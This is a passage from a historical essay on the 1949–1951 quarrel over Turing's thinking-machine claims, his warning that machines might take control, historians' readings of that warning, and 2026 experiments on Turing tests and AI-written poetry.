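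Turing also had a friend, Nicholas Furbank, who was an expert on Butler and published a book about him with Cambridge University Press in 1948. Furbank and Turing met at the end of that summer, probably too late for Furbank to have influenced the 1948 report. The passages that Gonçalves quotes from the book discuss whether all matter might have some sort of mind and do not mention machines in power. Gonçalves offers no evidence that Turing read the book. Still, Furbank could have reminded Turing of *Erewhon* at least as easily as Trethowan could, and the two friends had more than two years to talk about it before the broadcast.

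Gonçalves argues that Turing was already using Butler's main idea in his 1948 report, when he treated machines as a species that might rival mankind. This is plausible, since Turing had loved Butler's book as a boy. But the report does not mention Butler, and anyone familiar with evolution might have thought of the same comparison.

Turing does not seem to have taken his picture of the machines from Trethowan's letter, though it may have prompted him to name Butler. Trethowan had written of hostile machines, but the machines in Turing's talks are not hostile. They learn, outlast people and talk among themselves, and people fall behind. When Turing said that they would take control "in the way that is mentioned" in Butler's novel, he was referring his audience to a book in which the professor expects the machines to look after people.

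Turing's main opponents probably did not give him the idea that machines might gain power either, since none of them is on record as suggesting it. He had already written that machines might surpass people a year before the quarrel started, so he did not learn that from it. Trethowan and the editorial may have made him more willing to speak openly of machines in control, but the only evidence is that he did so after they had raised the matter.

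### Comfort, heresy and the intellectuals

The quarrel had a clearer effect on some of the wording, above all in the passage about comfort. Turing said it was customary "in a talk or article on this subject" to offer the comfort that machines could never imitate some human trait, and Jefferson had by then given two talks on the subject and published both. Turing refused to rule out a machine that wrote good English or one that sex-appeal might influence. Jefferson had demanded a sonnet and said that no mechanism could be "charmed by sex".

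Turing could also have had other people in mind. Hartree had just told the same listeners that the machine followed its instructions blindly and without thinking. Jones records that the physicist MacKay had told them in June 1950 that a computer's opinions were not its own and that it lacked imagination. Turing's 1950 paper contains a longer list of things that people said no machine could do, and he did not attribute the whole list to Jefferson. Nobody in the quarrel is known to have mentioned smoking a pipe. The idea of comfort also recalls the consolation he had suggested in the 1950 paper but would no longer offer in the broadcast.

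The title "A Heretical Theory" suits what had happened to Turing in 1949. In his 1948 report he had described the religious charge against him as irreverence, an offence against God. A heretic is a church member who denies the church's teaching, and the other members are supposed to shun him. Trethowan had asked responsible scientists to treat Turing much as a heretic when he urged them to dissociate themselves from his programme. The mention of Galileo, whom the Roman Catholic Church condemned for teaching that the earth moves, strengthens the resemblance, since Trethowan was a Catholic monk.

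But Turing would have had good reason to call himself a heretic even if no monk had written to The Times, because his view was unorthodox among his colleagues. In the talk he denied the commonplace that a machine cannot think for you, and most of the people who defended that commonplace in public were scientists. He told his listeners in May that most scientists probably regarded the phrase "mechanical brain" as "a mere newspaper stunt". He also quoted a mathematician who had told him that "you and I know" the machines are brains. In the script he first called this mathematician well known, then crossed the words out. Jones finds that among the mathematicians, physicists and engineers who broadcast about computers in these years, Turing was the exception in taking the comparison with brains seriously.

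The remark about intellectuals and their jobs owes much less to the quarrel. Jefferson and Polanyi were intellectuals who opposed Turing, and if Polanyi was on the panel, he may have felt that the remark was meant for him. But neither man is known to have mentioned losing his job, and Turing had chosen this target in his 1947 lecture, before either of them argued with him in public.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener was another possible influence on this part of the talk. On 30 April 1951, two weeks before Turing's broadcast, Wiener warned BBC listeners about automatic factories. He thought a machine able to replace a labourer might eventually cost only a few hundred pounds. A few people could then make a quick fortune while their former workers had no jobs, which he called "not a socially safe situation". But Wiener was worried about labourers and about who would own the machines, whereas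 Turing was making fun of professors, as he had since 1947.

### The quarrel and Turing's invitation to speak

Even if all this is right, the quarrel may have mattered mainly because it gave Turing an audience. Reporters had made him known as the man who believed in thinking machines, and Holme wanted him on the radio because of his paper in Mind. That paper quotes both Jefferson and Hartree, so the quarrel probably contributed to the invitation.

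Turing would probably have been invited to give his BBC talk without the quarrel, because the BBC was already interested in the subject. Jones counts 24 broadcasts about computers and related matters between 1946 and the end of 1956. In the autumn of 1950 Young, who had attended the Manchester seminar, gave the BBC's annual Reith Lectures on the human brain, and called one of them "Brains as Machines". A series by Britain's computer pioneers would very likely have included Turing, who had designed the ACE and was working with the Manchester machine. Newman or Polanyi could have suggested him to the '51 Society for the other talk, but no document shows that either did.

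The invitation also does not explain what Turing chose to say. Clow had found him reluctant to go beyond the facts about machines. Hartree, Newman and Williams, the three computer builders whose talks in the series were closest to his in subject or date, kept largely to how computers worked and what they could do. Turing used part of his twenty minutes to tell listeners that the machines might one day humble them. The passage about comfort shows that he still had his critics' arguments in mind.

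### How people responded in 1951

The BBC was pleased with the talk, and its producer reported that Turing had spoken "quite naturally and unaffectedly", although Clow had worried about his delivery. Turing was less sure. Sara Turing, in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), recalls listening to the recording at his house while he "stoutly refused" to join her. He found the courage to listen when the BBC repeated it in July. As far as she knew, people generally agreed that he had put his case very clearly.

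Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk for The Listener, wrote that every few minutes he had wanted to put up his hand like a schoolboy and ask what Turing meant. He noticed the warning and quoted the question of where we should be if machines could think. He too disliked the idea of a thinking machine, but "not, however, because it frightens me". He objected that it misused words, since saying that a machine thinks defines thought as something mechanical. Mays made much the same objection the following year.

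This is the only review of any of the five talks that Jones found. In 1949 Turing's few sentences about machines and sonnets brought reporters to the Newmans' door within a day and an indignant letter to The Times within three. His much graver remarks in 1951 seem to have caused no such stir. The Third Programme had a small audience used to difficult talks, and the warning was a short passage in a dense argument. The archive's entry for the script of *Can Digital Computers Think?* refers to a letter from Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster who later became a leading computer scientist, so at least one listener probably wrote to Turing about the talk.

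The press could still be nervous about computers that year. An article reprinted in *Computing in Cottonopolis*, written just before the Ferranti machine's official opening, called it "an alarming machine". The writer was troubled mainly by its arithmetic, as it could multiply two twelve-figure numbers 320 times a second, and felt that it lacked the friendliness of a tool like a plough. The writer also wondered whether the machine would solve "the problems of redundancy it may create". Turing told the newspaper that the machine would work on problems in pure mathematics, but that the main idea was to investigate the possibilities of such machines, which is close to what he had told The Times two years earlier. The article mentioned his paper in Mind and his plan to educate a "child-machine", but not any danger that machines might supersede people.

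Maurice Wilkes, who had designed the Cambridge computer and given the last talk in the BBC series, published *Can Machines Think?* (1951) in The Spectator on 10 August. He took up the imitation game from Turing's paper and said that no existing machine was in the least capable of passing. He also showed how a machine might appear to learn. A program for reading Morse code could compare each signal with a list of letters, count how often each letter came up and move the common ones to the top. It would get faster, slow down if the message changed to another language, and then speed up again. But if the language changed with every sentence, the method would fail unless the programmer had planned for that.

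Wilkes then imagined a general learning program that an operator could use to teach a machine any subject. The operator would tell the machine whether he approved of each answer, and the machine would keep changing its program to increase the approval it received as much as possible. Wilkes knew of no detailed proposal for doing this, although Turing had sketched something similar with pleasure and pain signals in his unpublished report of 1948. Wilkes also warned that arguments from a machine's lack of consciousness lead "all too rapidly to solipsism", which was Turing's answer to Jefferson. Wilkes did not discuss what such a machine might do once it had learned more than its operator.

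## How participants and historians later saw the quarrel

### What Turing and Jefferson said afterwards

Turing and Jefferson argued on the radio in January 1952, in a discussion published as Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* Newman also took part, and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite chaired. The BBC recorded the discussion on 10 January and broadcast it on the 14th and again on the 23rd.

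The next month Turing wrote to his friend Norman Routledge, signing the letter *Yours in distress*. He was glad that Routledge had enjoyed the broadcast but thought Jefferson "certainly was rather disappointing". He did not say why, but Hodges gives a possible reason in his 1983 biography, which Gonçalves quotes. Hodges writes that Turing called Jefferson an "old bumbler" because Jefferson never grasped the idea of the mind as a machine.

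Turing also told Routledge that he would shortly plead guilty to a charge of sexual offences with a young man. He feared that people would use this syllogism: Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, therefore machines do not think. The reasoning is deliberately absurd, since a man's private life has no bearing on what machines can do. But Turing had already met one opponent, Trethowan, who wanted people to shun Turing's opinions more than refute them. Routledge gave the letter to King's College, Cambridge, in 1990.

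Jefferson returned to the subject in speeches to learned societies in Manchester in 1953 and 1956. In the first, Gonçalves reports, he said that Turing credited machines with self-consciousness because they could make choices. This description made Turing's position much easier to reject, since any computer that tests a number and then picks its next step makes a choice of a sort.

Jefferson was warmer in a letter to Turing's mother on 18 December 1954, six months after her son's death. He called Turing "a sort of scientific Shelley", after the Romantic poet Percy Bysshe Shelley. This was high praise from a man who had used poetry as the test of a mind, but the letter was also a little condescending. Jefferson described Turing as childlike and absent-minded, and thought his genius had flared because he "had never quite grown up". Jefferson was consoling a bereaved mother and the passage does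 not mention machines, but later writers have relied heavily on the comparison with Shelley.

Jefferson's last known account of the quarrel is a 1960 postscript to the Lister Oration. *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* quotes part of it. Jefferson described the lecture as "a protest against jumping to conclusions", which is accurate but incomplete. In 1949 he had also warned that the idea of thinking machines served political dogmas and weakened religion. The quoted part omits this warning, so a reader who knew only that part would take the lecture for a purely scientific caution.

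He also wrote that Turing "believed passionately" that computers had "all but solved" the problem of mind and brain. Turing was passionate, but he never claimed this. In the 1950 paper, he said there was a mystery about consciousness and that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

Jefferson then retold the joke about sonnets. In his version, Turing conceded that a machine might not write a sonnet Jefferson could understand, but was sure it would "soon" write one that another computer might enjoy. In The Times, Turing had not said when this would happen and had conceded nothing about understanding. Jefferson also left out the claim that came before the joke, that nobody could draw the line at sonnets. An editorial in the British Medical Journal had garbled the remark in much the same way in 1949, in the issue that carried Jefferson's lecture, so he may have been remembering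 that. Or Turing may have told him a different version over dinner.

Wolfe Mays, who had attended the Manchester seminar, did not give his side until 2001. If he remembered correctly, Gilbert Ryle, the editor of *Mind*, had asked him for a reply to Turing's 1950 paper to appear in the same issue, but then turned it down as "too polemical".

### Frankenstein, comic strip or satire

Historians disagree about how seriously Turing meant his 1951 remarks about machines surpassing people and taking control. Jefferson had compared Turing to the poet Shelley, and Hodges added a darker comparison, writing that "There was a Shelley in him, but there was also a Frankenstein". He used the name Frankenstein for "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". In the novel by Shelley's wife Mary, Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and then abandons it in horror.

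Hodges based this portrait on the testimony of people who had known Turing, including Lyn Irvine, who had compared him to an alchemist. Gonçalves objects that Irvine's description was affectionate, and that the charge of irresponsibility repeats Trethowan's appeal to "responsible scientists" in 1949. The objection is fair, although Hodges could have reached the same judgment without Trethowan. A bigger weakness of the comparison with Frankenstein is that Frankenstein did not think about what his creature might do until he had made it, whereas Turing discussed the consequences of thinking machines on the radio when nobody was close to building one. Turing also proposed to educate his machines patiently, which is the duty Frankenstein neglected.

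Copeland discussed the remarks briefly in *The Essential Turing* in 2004. He called Turing's vision of the future "now hackneyed" and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves stops quoting there and takes Copeland to be suggesting that the remarks were childish comedy. But in his next sentence Copeland says that these images reveal Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were minuscule.

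Copeland cited nothing from 1949 on this point and gave no evidence of what Turing intended. He was judging how the passage read half a century later. Butler and Čapek had also written about machine takeover before 1951. A prediction on an old theme can still be serious, and Turing gave reasons for his, such as that the machines would not die.

Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, draws more on the events of 1949. She quotes Turing's forecast in The Times that machines would eventually compete with people on equal terms, and says that the press protested at the idea of "machines rising against their creator". Turing replied dryly, she notes, that the pig or the rat might also supersede us. She reads this as "gentle mockery" of the panic, with "a serious edge".

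Turing gave the answer nearly two years after the forecast and for a different purpose. He brought up the animals to contrast them with machines, a danger he said was much closer. The comparison is funny, but it makes the danger from machines look worse. Proudfoot herself says that Turing ended "chillingly" when he refused to offer any comfort, which is hard to describe as gentle mockery.

Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) goes further in the same direction. It treats the sonnet joke as satire on people who expected wonders from computers, and the remark about turning off the power as satire on people who feared them. To support the second reading, it argues that Turing signalled irony by citing Butler's *Erewhon*, itself a satire, and then added the sentence about the pig and the rat. But he named *Erewhon* in his talk to the '51 Society and mentioned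 the animals in the May broadcast, so nobody listening in May heard the supposed signal. The article also quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but omits the words that follow, "but not astronomically remote".

Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being satirical but insists that he was making a serious point against intellectuals who guarded their power. He compares Turing to the philosopher David Hume, who used irony to get a hearing for ideas that shocked people. He also argues that Turing imagined a utopia in which private individuals would bring up learning machines and power would be spread more widely. This has some support in Newman's 1955 memoir, where he recalls Turing imagining proud owners who said that "my machine", rather than "my little boy", had said a funny thing that morning.

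The other evidence for a utopia is weaker. Gonçalves relies on a sentence in the 1950 paper about "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams", and connects it with a long list of abilities that includes being kind and falling in love. In the paper, the sentence follows a much narrower claim, that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and change its programs to suit. It is also hard to see how machines that "take control" would spread power among people. Turing did tease intellectuals in the '51 Society talk, but in the broadcast he said that we should feel humbled "as a species".

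The British Medical Journal took the whole of Turing's June 1949 remark about sonnets lightly, yet he defended the claim in it the following year in *Mind*. A joke beside a claim is therefore no sign that Turing did not believe the claim, and historians who discount his 1951 remarks because they are funny risk repeating the journal's mistake. But he is not known to have said anything in 1949 about machines taking control, so the earlier exchange cannot settle whether he believed his 1951 prediction that they would.

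A better guide is a private letter that Turing wrote to Beatrice Worsley in about June 1951, within weeks of the broadcast. Gonçalves prints part of it. Turing told her that any attempt to draw a "sharp" line between what machines and brains can do would fail, and that he thought the difference was "largely a quantitative matter". He wrote that nobody would ever make a man by such methods: "It'll just be another species of the thinking genus." He admitted that a machine might need more storage than would ever be available, or that people might never find the right program.

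The letter contains two of the main ideas in the broadcast, that no human ability is safely out of a machine's reach and that thinking machines would be like another species. Worsley was a fellow specialist asking technical questions, and Turing had no reason to tease her, so the letter is good evidence that he meant both. It does not mention machines overtaking people or taking control, and the talks remain the only direct evidence for those views.

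### The seventy-fifth anniversary

The same disagreement came up at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of the 1950 paper. According to The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, almost all the speakers agreed that the test was "pretty meaningless". Sarah Dillon, a professor of English, warned that Turing "was kidding quite a lot of the time". The main complaint was that people see minds everywhere. The computer scientist Alan Kay pointed out that a puppet's gestures move us even though we know it is made of wood. In the 1960s some users of ELIZA, a very simple conversation program by Joseph Weizenbaum, mistook it for a person.

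Jefferson had made this complaint in 1949, when he imagined a good demonstrator persuading credulous visitors that a toy was a tortoise. In a November 2025 reply to critics of the test, Gonçalves points out that Turing was aware of the problem even earlier, when he called intelligence an emotional idea in his 1948 report. Gonçalves blames Weizenbaum for turning a question about what machines can learn into one about how easily people are fooled.

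Gonçalves also argues that Turing's test excludes any machine that engineers have prepared to pass it. He cites the '51 Society talk, in which Turing said that a teacher who arranged a machine's experiences to produce a structure planned in advance would be cheating, almost like having a man inside the machine. In 2024 Gonçalves concluded from this rule that nobody had ever seen a practical Turing test, but in 2025 he wrote that machines can now pass.

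The 1950 paper does not support such a strict rule. Turing described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator. The warning about cheating concerns how a machine acquires its intelligence, and it makes sense as a rule for experiments on learning. A machine that had learned a great deal could still be told to pose as a person, much as the man in the original game tries to pass as a woman.

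### Jefferson's demand and the machines of 2026

The rule matters because the instructions greatly affect the results. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises trials by Jones and Bergen in which interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to adopt a persona. With the best instructions Jones and Bergen found for it, the older GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for people. Both models beat Turing's forecast that, by about the year 2000, interrogators would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. But *Who are you?* points out that this forecast is separate from the test itself, which is whether interrogators go wrong as often with a machine as they do when a man imitates a woman.

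Language models can also pass the Turing test outside English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish. Each of the roughly 66 participants acted both as a judge and as a respondent for someone else, and judges could ask whatever they liked. Most participants were familiar with language models, and 55 used them at least once a month.

Turing joked that a machine would be the best judge of a machine's work, and a recent experiment gave machines that role. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as interrogators alongside people, and gave the interrogators answers written by people and by models of the same generation.

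Jefferson asked for a poem, however, and several recent experiments have tested whether readers can tell a machine's poems from a person's. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 students and graduates each read six poems, half by established poets and half by a language model writing as "Naomi Efron". They attributed the poets' work to a human 54 per cent of the time, and the model's 52 per cent of the time. With only 150 judgments on each kind of poem, readers may have had some ability to tell them apart that the experiment missed, but it was small at most.

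Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, tested 144 students in Tokyo on 12 haiku from each of six models, mixed with 12 by people. The students did no better than chance at judging whether a person or a model had written the haiku by GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They were right about 59 to 67 per cent of the time with three of the smaller models.

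Jefferson's phrase "the chance fall of symbols" only partly describes these haiku. The models picked their words partly at random, but from words their training had made likely, and the researchers threw out any haiku that broke the rules of the form.

Readers may even prefer poems written by a machine. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people read ten poems without being told who wrote them. Five were by poets from Chaucer to the present, and five were by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. The readers were right 47.3 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They thought 61 per cent of the machine's poems were written by humans, compared with 55 per cent of the poets' poems. On a seven-point scale, they rated the machine's poems 5.30 on average and the poets' 4.18.

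Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it, whoever had written it. Chen and colleagues found that 9,152 people who judged pictures also tended to attribute the ones they liked to humans. One explanation they consider is that people moved by a work conclude that a mind must have produced it. Jefferson thought a poem could not prove that there was a mind behind it, and the readers' errors support him on that point.

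Readers' failure to spot the machine is also weak evidence that the machine is sophisticated. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment with a far simpler program, in which readers wrongly attributed 53.8 per cent of the machine's poems to people. Differences invisible in one poem may appear across thousands. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) compared 1,513 poems by 11 human authors with a similar number by each of three models imitating them. The people used 13,574 different words, while the most varied of the models used 8,480 in a larger body of text.

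All these experiments address the first half of Jefferson's demand, that a machine write a sonnet or something comparable. Machines have met it, at least to the satisfaction of ordinary readers. The second half was that the machine write "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written the poem. None of the experiments tests this, because the readers saw only finished poems and could not question whoever wrote them.

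An interrogator in an imitation game could ask the machine for a poem and then question it about the poem, as Turing's imaginary examiner did. Even if the machine answered well, the interrogator could not tell from its answers whether a feeling had caused the poem.
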